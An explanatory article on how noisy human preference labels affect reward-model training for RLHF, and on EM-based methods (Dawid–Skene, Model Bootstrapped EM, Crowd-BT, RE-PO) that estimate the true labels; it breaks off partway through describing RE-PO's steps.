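# Estimating the true labels behind noisy human preferences when training reward models

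## What does a reward model learn from, and how inconsistent are its labels?

A reward model scores an AI's answers, and its scores are meant to match human preference. Companies that build chat assistants rely on reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but almost anyone can pick the better of two. Two people often choose differently between the same two answers, and one person may choose differently when shown them again. An older statistical method for unreliable labels treats each recorded label as an imperfect reading of a hidden correct one, and alternates between estimating the hidden labels and fitting a model to the estimates. How much this can help a reward model depends on what its labels are and what kinds of errors they contain.

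### From comparisons to scores

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the three usual stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. Second, they sample two answers to the same prompt, ask an annotator which is better, and train a reward model on many such comparisons. Each comparison is called a preference pair, and the annotator's recorded choice is its observed label, whether or not it is correct. The reward model often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with one extra layer that turns a prompt and answer into a single number. Third, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model (now called the policy) so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, partly because the reward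 model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

Annotators record choices and never scores, so training needs a rule that links the two. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers. Their difference is the reward margin, and the rule turns it into a probability:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

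The function σ is logistic, so a margin of zero gives a probability of one half, and large positive margins give probabilities close to one. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the margin is 1 and the model gives A a probability of 0.73. Training minimises the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. For any pair, the difference between these two losses equals the margin, which explains much of the damage that wrong labels do.

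The score of 1.5 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, explains that the comparisons constrain only differences between scores, so adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss.

The Bradley–Terry model allows some inconsistency. In the example, it gives B a 27% chance of being preferred. But it assumes annotators choose the lower-reward response less often as the gap between the two rewards grows. Misreading an obvious pair doesn't fit that pattern, and the ordinary loss has no term for this kind of error.

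Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference pairs, so wrong labels affect it directly. An answer's implied score is β · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)), where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the frozen starting model, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the method keeps the trained model close to the starting model. The scores then go into the same logistic function and log loss used to train a reward model. With β = 0.5, a model that has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one has a margin of 0.69, which corresponds to a preference probability of two thirds.

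### Where the inconsistency comes from

Some observed labels are simply mistakes. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Somebody asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator preferred the reply "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. Mistakes are easiest to prove when annotators also grade each answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) counts a label as an error rather than a difference of opinion when the chosen answer is graded "normal" and the rejected one "good".

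Annotators are unlikely to catch their own mistakes when they review their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of answers and then justify each choice on a separate page. On a fifth of the trials, that page showed the rejected answer as if the participant had picked it. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and some confidently justified choices they had not made. The page did not show the two answers side by side, so the experiment tests memory and attachment to a choice more than judgement. Still, people who firmly preferred one answer should have noticed more often.

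Careless annotators are a separate problem. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) describes paid workers, or bots posing as workers, who click the same side every time, and tired workers who judge clear pairs properly but click one side when a pair is confusing. The first group is easy to find if the order of the answers is random, but the second looks much like honest workers who find the confusing pairs hard.

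Many pairs are close in quality. One HH-RLHF prompt asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both answers are short questions about what kind of running or programme the user wants, so neither choice would be a mistake. People are also less consistent on close pairs when they judge them twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and a repeat verdict of "about the same" lowers the figure without being a reversal. Even so, people did not repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences, and differences in taste between annotators cannot explain this, because each person's choices were compared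 with their own earlier ones.

People differ in their tastes and values, for instance over length or caution, which makes it doubtful that a single correct label exists. Methods for noisy labels nevertheless assume a latent true label, an unobserved choice taken to be correct, and treat the observed label as a possibly faulty copy of it.

Errors that annotators share are the hardest to deal with, because agreement between annotators doesn't reveal them. Two familiar examples in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are that longer answers look more helpful and that annotators prefer fluent wrong answers to halting correct ones. Language models, which developers increasingly use as judges in place of people, also share errors. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three AI judges agreed with one another about 80% of the time and with humans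 about 70%. All three tended to favour the second answer, although the order was random, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it in over 60% of cases.

Inconsistent annotators can also be biased in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Dropping the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the rating gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. But if the bias is real, averaging over more annotators will not remove it.

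### How much inconsistency there is

In 2024, Wang and colleagues reported that annotators agree about 60% to 70% of the time. They cited agreement rates of 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers.

The rate at which annotators agree can be used to estimate roughly how often their labels are wrong. Let η, the annotator reliability, be the probability that an observed label matches the latent true label, so that 1 − η is the flip rate. Two annotators with the same η who err independently agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability η² + (1 − η)². Agreement of 0.6 then implies a flip rate of about 28%, and agreement of 0.7 implies about 18%. This estimate relies on strong assumptions. Shared errors raise agreement without making anyone more reliable, and differing values lower it even when nobody has erred.

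More recent agreement rates fall both above and below the old range, mostly depending on the task. *TaP* (2025) found human agreement near 80% on 300 sampled preference pairs, and *HEART* (2026), a benchmark of emotional-support conversations, found 79.5%. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56.0% of the time, not much better than chance. Wu's participants matched the existing HH-RLHF labels at almost the same rate, 56.1%.

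Published agreement figures also depend on whether they were computed before or after the data was cleaned. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the individual annotations behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, from before any clean-up. It reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.890 for a successor to HelpSteer2. Its annotators were better qualified, but the NVIDIA team had also collected three to five annotations per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded pairs where even those three differed widely. A kappa computed after that filtering measures agreement in the remaining data and is a poor guide to how often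 people disagree.

Annotator error seems to account for a modest part of the disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better, with at least one of them holding more than a slight preference, on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Annotators held strong preferences on both sides in 11% and 15% of all pairs. In a hand-checked sample of all the disputed pairs, factual errors and other faults in the answers, which some annotators may have missed, played a part in 14% and 24% of cases, or about five or six of every hundred pairs in each dataset. This is a lower bound on mistakes, because a fault that every annotator missed produces no disagreement.

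Other researchers have tried to estimate the share of wrong labels without asking anyone to label the data again. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran a program called Cleanlab on five public datasets. Cleanlab compares each recorded label with a classifier's predictions and flags the labels that look wrong.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Flagged |
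|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | humans and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | humans | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | humans | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | humans | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The table shows how many labels a classifier flagged as likely errors, so it does not establish that almost half of SHP is wrong. A classifier that cannot predict the labels will disagree with many correct ones, and one that shares the annotators' bias will accept many wrong ones. The two largest figures, for HH-RLHF and SHP, are also doubtful because Pan and colleagues use labels on single answers, whereas these datasets record comparisons. An answer can be good and still lose to a better one, so "rejected" is a poor label for it even when the comparison was sound.

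A check on whole pairs gives a lower number for HH-RLHF. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders and averaged their margins. For about 25% of the training pairs, the average was negative, so the models scored the rejected answer higher even after training on the opposite label. To test these results, the team had GPT-4 label the validation set. The original label matched GPT-4's for only 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the most negative margins, compared with 54.4% near a margin of zero and 95.6% at the top. The negative margins are therefore far from random, but GPT-4 may share biases with the reward models, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

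### What wrong labels do to training

Pan and colleagues write the expected loss on noisy data as a weighted sum, and the formula carries over from single answers to pairs. For a pair whose label is correct with probability η:

expected loss = η · (loss on the true label) + (1 − η) · (loss on the wrong label)

The second term is the trouble. A model can lower it only by giving more probability to the wrong choice, so ordinary training partly pays for fitting the errors. The same team's later paper, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, rearranges the sum as the clean loss plus the flip rate times the difference between the two losses. For the Bradley–Terry model that difference is just the margin m in favour of the truly better answer, which gives:

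expected loss = −log σ(m) + (1 − η) · m

Without label errors, a model that ranked the better answer higher could keep lowering its loss indefinitely by widening the margin. With errors, the second term penalises larger margins, and the loss is lowest where σ(m) = η. The best margin is therefore 2.20 at a flip rate of 10%, 1.39 at 20% and 0.41 at 40%. Its sign stays correct as long as annotators are right more than half the time. If most annotators make the same mistake on a type of pair, η falls below one half, the best margin becomes negative, and more data reinforces the mistake. A large model can also memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging over them, a danger both of these papers stress.

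Random label errors should therefore shrink margins well before they reduce accuracy, and Wu found this in training. Wu swapped between 0% and 50% of the HH-RLHF labels at random, in addition to the unknown number of errors already in the dataset, and trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and two billion parameters. The average margin fell by half at a swap rate of 16.3% for the small model and 32.6% for the large one, while accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points at a 10% swap rate. So accuracy on held-out pairs, the usual check on a reward model, is a poor way to detect label errors. When Wu used the models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, the one trained with half the labels swapped chose no better than chance, even though the scores of its picks kept rising as the pool grew.

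Which pairs are mislabeled also matters. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is a little surprising, because a single flip on a clear pair adds more to the loss. Wu explains that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. People are also least consistent when labeling these pairs.

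*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) estimates that additional label noise lowers a model's win rate much more when the labels are already very noisy. The three Google researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the true preferences. Simulated annotators then labelled pairs of generated answers at a chosen flip rate, and the researchers used DPO to train a much smaller language model on those labels. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's. Below a flip rate of 30%, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, they lowered it by twenty to thirty. Even at 45%, the trained model still beat the starting one on more than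 half of the test prompts.

If the flip rates of 18% to 28% implied by the old agreement figures are about right, most preference data falls in the milder region. Gao, Alon and Metzler's survey of earlier work gives rates of 19% to 37% for crowd workers, which extends well towards the steep part. Their "true" labels came from a model trained on human comparisons, including any errors in those comparisons. They tried purely random flips, flips that were likelier on close pairs, and random error in the scores, and found that the rate of noise mattered but its type did not. None of their simulated annotators consistently favoured longer or more confident answers, so that finding does not extend to errors that annotators share.

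## How do methods that estimate the true labels and fit a classifier in turns work?

The oldest of these methods comes from medical statistics. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated how often each observer makes mistakes in a patient's record when nobody knows the true answers. They used expectation–maximisation (EM), an algorithm they called "slow but sure", which alternates between estimating hidden variables (here, the true labels) and refitting parameters (the observers' error rates) to those estimates. Later methods add a classifier that also takes the items themselves as input.

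### Weighing votes by reliability

In Dawid and Skene's model, every item has one hidden true label, and every annotator has a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each recorded label for each true label. For a preference pair, the labels could be "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better". If an annotator picks the first answer 95% of the time regardless of which is better, their votes carry no information about the true label. The simplest version replaces the table with a single number per annotator, the reliability η. Both versions assume that annotators make mistakes independently of each other, given the true label.

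Suppose three annotators with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 vote A, B and B, and that A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better. So A is correct with probability 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, even though the majority chose B. A vote from an annotator with reliability η multiplies the odds of the chosen option by η / (1 − η), which is 9 for the first annotator and 1.5 for the others. It would therefore take six annotators with reliability 0.6 to outvote the first.

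We don't know the annotators' reliabilities at the start, but we can calculate them from how often the annotators agree. When two annotators differ in reliability, the agreement formula for equally reliable ones becomes 2 × agreement − 1 = (2η₁ − 1)(2η₂ − 1). In the example, the strong annotator agrees with each weak one on 58% of pairs, and the weak ones agree with each other on 52%. This gives three equations in three unknowns, with the solution 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reviews the general result that three annotators are enough if they label enough of the same items and their confusion matrices are invertible.

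EM gets there by repeated estimation:

1. Give each possible label of an item a starting weight equal to its share of the votes.
2. M-step: set each annotator's reliability to the average weight of the labels that the annotator chose.
3. E-step: recompute the weights with Bayes' rule, as in the example above, using the new reliabilities.
4. Repeat the M-step and the E-step until the numbers stop changing.

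If the three annotators label 100 pairs and their votes fall in the expected proportions, the first M-step gives estimated accuracies of 0.72, 0.70 and 0.70. Five rounds later the estimates are 0.74, 0.65 and 0.65, and they slowly approach the true values over hundreds more rounds. No round can make the recorded labels less probable under the model, but EM can stop at a local optimum. The votes are also equally probable if every true label is reversed and each η is replaced with 1 − η. Starting from the majority vote helps EM avoid this reversed solution, as long as most annotators are right more than half the time.

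The gains on real data are worth having. Ibrahim and colleagues give the share of wrong labels after a majority vote and after EM on three datasets from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks:

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Majority vote | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (text retrieval) | 19,033 | 762 | 34.85% | 30.02% |
| Bluebird | 108 | 39 | 21.29% | 12.03% |
| RTE (textual entailment) | 800 | 164 | 10.31% | 7.25% |

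Better starting points for EM improved on these figures by less than half a percentage point.

These gains depend on annotators differing in reliability. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) considers equally reliable annotators who choose between two labels and flip either one at the same rate. It proves that majority vote matches the best possible estimate on every item if and only if the frequency of each class lies between the flip rate and one minus the flip rate. When preference pairs are in random order, the response in each position is better about half the time, so this condition always holds and EM can't improve on majority vote if annotators are equally reliable.

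When annotators share errors, the independence assumption fails and EM overestimates their reliability. The risk is greater when the annotators are language models. *Label Curation Using Agentic AI* (2026) describes a Dawid–Skene algorithm that estimates a confusion matrix for each AI annotator. A confusion matrix can capture one AI judge's tendency to favour the second answer, but if all the judges share a bias that depends on the content, such as a preference for long answers, their agreement counts as evidence that they are right.

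### When each item has one label

Many preference datasets record only one choice per pair, so EM lacks the agreement rates it needs. *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) points out that EM then estimates every annotator to be perfect. The majority vote on an item with one label is that label, so every annotator always agrees with the majority. The M-step sets every reliability to 1, and the next E-step gives every recorded label a weight of 1.

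Starting from a lower reliability doesn't help. If the classes are balanced and EM starts with a reliability of 0.8 for an annotator, the E-step gives each of that annotator's labels a 0.8 probability of being correct, and the M-step averages these probabilities back to 0.8. In this case, EM leaves any starting value unchanged, because a single vote is equally likely to favor either answer, whatever the voter's reliability. The missing information has to come from the content of the items, which a classifier can use.

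### Model Bootstrapped EM

Khetan and colleagues fill the gap by letting a classifier play the part of the other annotators. Their algorithm, Model Bootstrapped EM, runs as follows when every item has one label:

1. Train a classifier on the raw labels, as if all of them were correct.
2. Run the classifier on the training items and record its most likely label for each.
3. Treat those predictions as the truth. Compute each annotator's confusion matrix by counting how often the annotator's labels match them, and compute the class frequencies from the same predictions.
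4. For each item, use Bayes' rule to combine the annotator's confusion matrix with the class frequencies into a posterior weight for each possible label.
5. Retrain the classifier on all the possible labels at once, multiplying the loss on each by its weight.

Two rounds of training were enough in the experiments. Suppose one annotator matches the classifier on 180 of 200 pairs and another on 120 of 200, with balanced classes and equal error rates in both directions. The answer the first annotator chooses then gets a weight of 0.9, and the rejected answer gets 0.1. For the second annotator, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. When a pair's reward margin is zero, a label pushes the margin in proportion to the chosen answer's weight minus one half, so the first annotator's label pushes four times as hard as the second's (0.4 versus 0.1).

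The classifier doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. If it is right on 80% of pairs and its errors are unrelated to the annotators', it agrees with a perfect annotator 80% of the time, with one who is right 90% of the time 74% of the time, and with one who answers at random 50% of the time. These agreement rates understate the accuracy of the first two annotators but put all three in the right order. If the classifier memorises its training labels, though, it agrees perfectly with every annotator, and the algorithm can distinguish them no better than ordinary EM can. In their proofs, Khetan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming fresh data at each step, which in practice would mean scoring annotators on items held out of training.

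The posterior weight in step 4 depends on the annotator's reliability and the class frequencies, but not on the classifier's prediction for that item. If the HH-RLHF annotator who preferred "That's a tough one" to sensible advice on studying has a reliability of 0.9, that label keeps a weight of 0.9 even if the classifier gives it a very low probability. Model Bootstrapped EM can therefore give less weight to careless annotators, but it can't detect an occasional mistake by a careful one.

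An earlier method does use the prediction. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, were training software to spot cancer in medical images from the opinions of several radiologists, because the true answer requires a biopsy. Their E-step treats the classifier as one more voter. For a single label from an annotator of reliability η, where the classifier gives that label a probability of p, the posterior weight is:

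w = ηp / (ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p))

If the classifier gives "That's a tough one" a 2% chance of being the better reply, the weight drops from 0.9 to 0.16. The M-step then refits the annotators' error rates and the classifier to these weights. This version can correct individual labeling mistakes, but it also lets the classifier's errors directly affect the weights.

*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes forward correction, perhaps the most common approach today. This method adjusts the prediction instead of explicitly estimating the true label. With the same numbers, the chance that this annotator would record "That's a tough one" as the better reply is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.116. Training raises the probability of whatever the annotator recorded.

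### One label each, or several?

If a classifier can score annotators who never label the same item, a developer with a fixed budget might do better to label more items once than fewer items several times. Khetan and colleagues derived an upper bound on the classifier's error. For a fixed total number of labels and r labels per item, the bound is proportional to √r / (1 − 2β), where β is the average weight on the wrong label. Collecting more labels per item lowers β but raises √r, because fewer items get labeled.

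When each item has one label from an annotator who errs with probability ρ, β is 2ρ(1 − ρ). At an accuracy of 0.9, the expression is 1.56 with one label per item and 1.93 with three, so one label is better. At 0.8, it is 2.78 with one label and 2.62 with three, so three are better. The two values are equal at an accuracy of about 0.825, which is the threshold above which Khetan and colleagues report that one label per item is optimal.

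Older agreement figures imply flip rates of 18% to 28%, which would put preference annotators' accuracy between 0.72 and 0.82, just below the threshold. But the threshold comes from comparing upper bounds on error, and it assumes two-way choices, equally reliable annotators and free unlabelled items. In experiments, single labels remained the best choice at much lower accuracy. Khetan and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, and simulated 100 annotators, of whom about a fifth were always right and the rest labelled at random. For a fixed number of labels, the error was still lowest with one label per image. Model Bootstrapped EM also did nearly as well as a version given the true confusion matrices.

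Simulated annotators of this kind are unusually easy to sort. Khetan and colleagues also used the raw annotations behind MS-COCO, a photo collection in which workers marked which of 80 kinds of object appear. They trained on 35,000 images with about nine annotations each and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found:

| Training labels | F1 score |
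|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.433 |
| EM | 0.447 |
| Model Bootstrapped EM | 0.451 |
| True labels | 0.512 |

With nine labels per image, Model Bootstrapped EM closed less than a quarter of the gap between majority voting and true labels, and most of that gain came from ordinary EM. EM has plenty of agreement data with that many labels, and a classifier adds least. When the researchers held the total at 35,000 labels, Model Bootstrapped EM did much better than both majority voting and ordinary EM at one or a few labels per image.

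Reliability weights reduce the influence of the worst annotators, but in reward models they also shrink margins that label noise has already shrunk, which a classification score doesn't show. For example, if every annotator has a reliability of 0.8, the truly better answer receives an average weight of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best margin is then 0.75, compared with 1.39 for ordinary training on the same noisy labels.

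### Changing the labels themselves

Model Bootstrapped EM needs a record of who labelled what, which public datasets often omit. *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues, 2018) uses neither annotator identities nor any estimate of reliability. It treats the labels as unknowns, like the network's parameters, and adjusts both to lower the same loss.

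In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, researchers first trained an image classifier on the noisy labels for 70 epochs, or passes through the data. After each later epoch, they replaced every label with the network's predicted probabilities, averaged over the last ten epochs to smooth out errors. After 200 epochs they discarded the network, kept the labels and trained a new network on them. The original labels therefore influenced the final network only through what the first network learned from them.

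#### Why a high learning rate helps

Replacing labels this way works only if the network has learned the general pattern without memorising individual errors. Tanaka and colleagues found that this depended on the learning rate, which scales each parameter update. At a rate of 0.02, accuracy on test images rose early and then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels, while at 0.2 it stayed high until the end. At high learning rates, the training loss was higher when more labels were wrong, but at low rates it ended near zero even when 90% of the labels were random.

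Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, explain mathematically why a large learning rate can keep a network from fitting wrong labels. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature c, each step of gradient descent with learning rate s multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − sc. When sc exceeds 2, every step overshoots by more than the last, and the network cannot settle there. A learning rate of 0.2 rules out minima with a curvature above 10, while a rate of 0.02 allows curvatures up to 100. To fit a wrong label among correct neighbours, a network must bend sharply at one point, and the loss has high curvature at such solutions. For n noisy data points, Qiao and colleagues prove that gradient descent cannot settle on a solution that fits them all unless the learning rate shrinks roughly as 1/n². Their proof covers networks with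 one hidden layer and a single input number, so it applies to large models only by analogy.

Relabelling also has to begin after the network has learned the pattern and before it learns the errors. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves, for a small image network and simplified data, that the network first fits the correctly labelled samples and only later memorises the rest. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks memorised noisy labels faster than clean ones on arithmetic tasks, and on handwritten digits too, when each update used the whole dataset. Reward models, however, normally train on small batches, and the predictions of those that Wang and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF still differed from about a quarter of the training labels. That suggests memorisation can be far from complete, at least for those models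 and that amount of training.

In Tanaka and colleagues' experiments, accuracy depended heavily on when relabelling began. With 70% of the CIFAR-10 labels replaced at random, validation accuracy was 38.0% when relabelling started immediately and 84.7% when it started at epoch 50.

#### What stops the labels from collapsing

When the algorithm can change the labels, it can reduce the loss to zero without learning to classify. For example, the network can predict "cat" for every image while the algorithm changes every label to "cat". To discourage this, Tanaka and colleagues add a term to the loss that grows as the network's average prediction moves away from the known class frequencies. With two equally common classes, the term is zero when predictions average 50–50 and about 1.6 when they average 99–1.

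If each label equals the network's predicted probabilities, the main loss no longer changes the network and training stalls. A second loss term, the entropy of each prediction, keeps training going. Entropy is high when the probability is spread across classes and zero when it is all on one class, so minimizing it pushes the network to favor one class for each example.

The frequency and entropy terms both fit preference data poorly. A reward model cannot always choose the first answer, because swapping the two answers reverses the sign of its margin. But it could learn to always prefer the longer answer and relabel every pair to match. This would still satisfy the frequency term, because the longer answer comes first about half the time when the order is random. The entropy term pushes every pair towards certainty, even when people have good reason to disagree.

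On CIFAR-10 images with half the labels replaced at random, the method reached 89.8% test accuracy, while ordinary training ended at 55.3%. Ordinary training reached 85.0% at its best epoch, so much of the difference comes from avoiding memorisation of the noisy labels late in training. On Clothing1M, a million shop photos whose labels came from the sellers' text and were about 62% correct, the method reached 72.2%, and ordinary training reached 69.2% at its best.

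Relabelling did much worse when another neural network had produced the errors. Tanaka and colleagues labelled CIFAR-10 by clustering the internal features of a pre-trained network, which gave labels that were 62.5% correct. The new network fitted these wrong labels more easily than a smaller number of random errors, so relabelling left too many of them in place, and test accuracy was lower than with random errors. Preference labels from an AI judge may be noisy in the same way, since the reward model often resembles the judge that made the errors.

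### Soft weights or hard relabelling

All these methods estimate the true label, and they can train the classifier on that estimate in two ways. Soft weighting trains it on every possible label, weighted by probability. Hard relabelling trains it on only the most likely label, which is often called a pseudo-label when a model supplies it.

With soft weighting, the loss for a pair where A is correct with probability 0.8 is lowest at a margin of 1.39, the same as when training on labels with a 20% flip rate. With hard relabelling, the loss keeps falling as the margin widens. Hard relabelling also treats estimates of 0.51 and 0.99 the same. Raykar and colleagues note that software that accepts only hard labels can imitate a soft weight of 0.8 by training on eight copies of the item with one label and two with the other.

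Khetan and colleagues use the classifier's hard predictions to score annotators, and soft weights to retrain the classifier. Tanaka and colleagues compared soft and hard labels on CIFAR-10 with 70% random labels. Soft labels led to 86.0% test accuracy, and the best hard-label variant, which changed only the 500 most doubtful labels per epoch, reached 85.7%. The soft probabilities also helped show which labels were reliable, information that is lost when the next round trains on hard labels. Final labels with a probability above 0.99 were correct 97.5% of the time, compared with 53.3% for those with a probability below 0.9.

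Hard relabelling can still help, even though the model learned only from the noisy labels. Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*. A model that averages over many random errors is usually right about items far from the boundary between the classes, even those whose given label was wrong. The predicted labels can therefore be more accurate than the originals. They prove that one round of retraining on these predictions raises accuracy for a linear classifier when labels are flipped at random at a rate near one half and the dataset's size is within a certain range. In their illustration, retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.67% when the classes were far apart but did not improve it when they were close together.

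Preference data looks more like the second case because so many pairs are close in quality. Its errors are also less random than the proof requires. Relabelling can also reinforce a model's early mistakes, a problem called confirmation bias. Das and colleagues' more cautious variant retrains only on items where the model's prediction matches the given label. It raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, with labels randomised to protect privacy. On HH-RLHF, the same rule would discard the roughly one quarter of pairs on which Wang and colleagues' models disagreed with the labels, including correct labels that the models had failed to learn.

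## How is the method carried over to reward models?

Researchers combined Bradley–Terry scores with annotator reliability to build rankings before anyone applied the combination to AI answers. To rank 491 documents by reading difficulty, Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, showed 624 online workers pairs of passages and asked which was harder to read. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model assumes every worker is equally reliable, while their method, Crowd-BT, estimates a reliability η for each worker along with the documents' scores. Recent methods for AI feedback keep this formula and replace the table of scores with a neural network.

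### Reliability inside the Bradley–Terry model

Let p be the model probability, the chance that the chosen answer is truly the preferred one. An annotator can arrive at the recorded choice in two ways. Either the chosen answer is truly preferred and the annotator reports this correctly, with probability ηp, or the other answer is preferred and the annotator gets it wrong, with probability (1 − η)(1 − p). The sum is the probability of the observed label:

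P(observed label) = ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

If η is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If η is 0.5, the sum is one half whatever the scores are, so a worker who clicks at random doesn't affect the scores. If η is 0, the model treats every choice as if a perfect annotator had made the opposite one. Crowd-BT can therefore learn from workers who misunderstood the instructions and chose the wrong passage every time.

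Chen and colleagues maximise the probability of all the recorded choices directly, without computing posterior weights. They adjust the scores with the reliabilities held fixed, then the reliabilities with the scores held fixed, and repeat. They start every reliability η at 1 because they assume most workers are competent. This steers the search away from the mirror-image solution, in which every preference is reversed. Crowd-BT ordered about 70% of document pairs correctly, against 68% for the ordinary model.

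Crowd-BT benefits from repeated comparisons of the same documents. The workers made 12,728 comparisons and each document appeared in about 52 of them, so any one worker's mistake could be checked against dozens of other judgements. An AI answer typically appears in only one pair or a few. If each answer had its own free score, the best fit to a single comparison would be an infinite gap between the two scores, which would reveal nothing about the annotator. A reward model instead computes its scores from the text, so the evidence about one pair comes from similar pairs that other people labelled.

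### The E-step and the M-step for preference pairs

In the E-step, Bayes' rule divides the first of the two probabilities by their sum, which gives the same posterior weight that Raykar and colleagues used for medical images:

w = ηp / (ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p))

Suppose an annotator has η = 0.8. If the model gives the chosen answer p = 0.7, the two probabilities are 0.56 and 0.06, and w = 0.56 / 0.62 = 0.90. If p = 0.1, they are 0.08 and 0.18, and w = 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.31. The annotator is equally reliable in both cases, so the difference in w comes from p.

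Because p is the logistic function of the reward margin m, the weight has a simpler form:

w = σ(m + log(η / (1 − η)))

The E-step adds a constant to the margin, which is 1.39 for η = 0.8. The weight falls below one half when p, the model's probability for the chosen answer, falls below 1 − η. For an annotator who errs 20% of the time, this happens when p is below 0.2.

For the M-step, imagine knowing which labels were correct. A correct label would add log(ηp) to the log-likelihood, and a wrong one would add log((1 − η)(1 − p)). EM weights these terms by w and 1 − w, and the result splits into two parts:

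[w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p)] + [w log η + (1 − w) log(1 − η)]

The first part involves only the reward model and the second only the annotator, so the M-step can treat them separately. Reversing the sign of the first part gives the loss for training the reward model:

loss = −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p)

The second part, summed over all of an annotator's labels, is highest when η equals the average weight of those labels. If the two labels above were the annotator's only ones, η would fall from 0.80 to 0.61. With the reward model unchanged, the next E-step would lower the weights to 0.78 and 0.15. Two labels are far too few for a fair estimate, but the example shows how a contradicted label also reduces trust in the annotator's labels on every other pair.

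### RE-PO

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply these steps to DPO, computing p from the language model's implied scores. Exact EM would recompute every weight and reliability after each full round of training, which is expensive for a large model. RE-PO works on one small batch at a time:

1. Compute p for each pair in the batch from the current language model, and then w from the annotator's current η.
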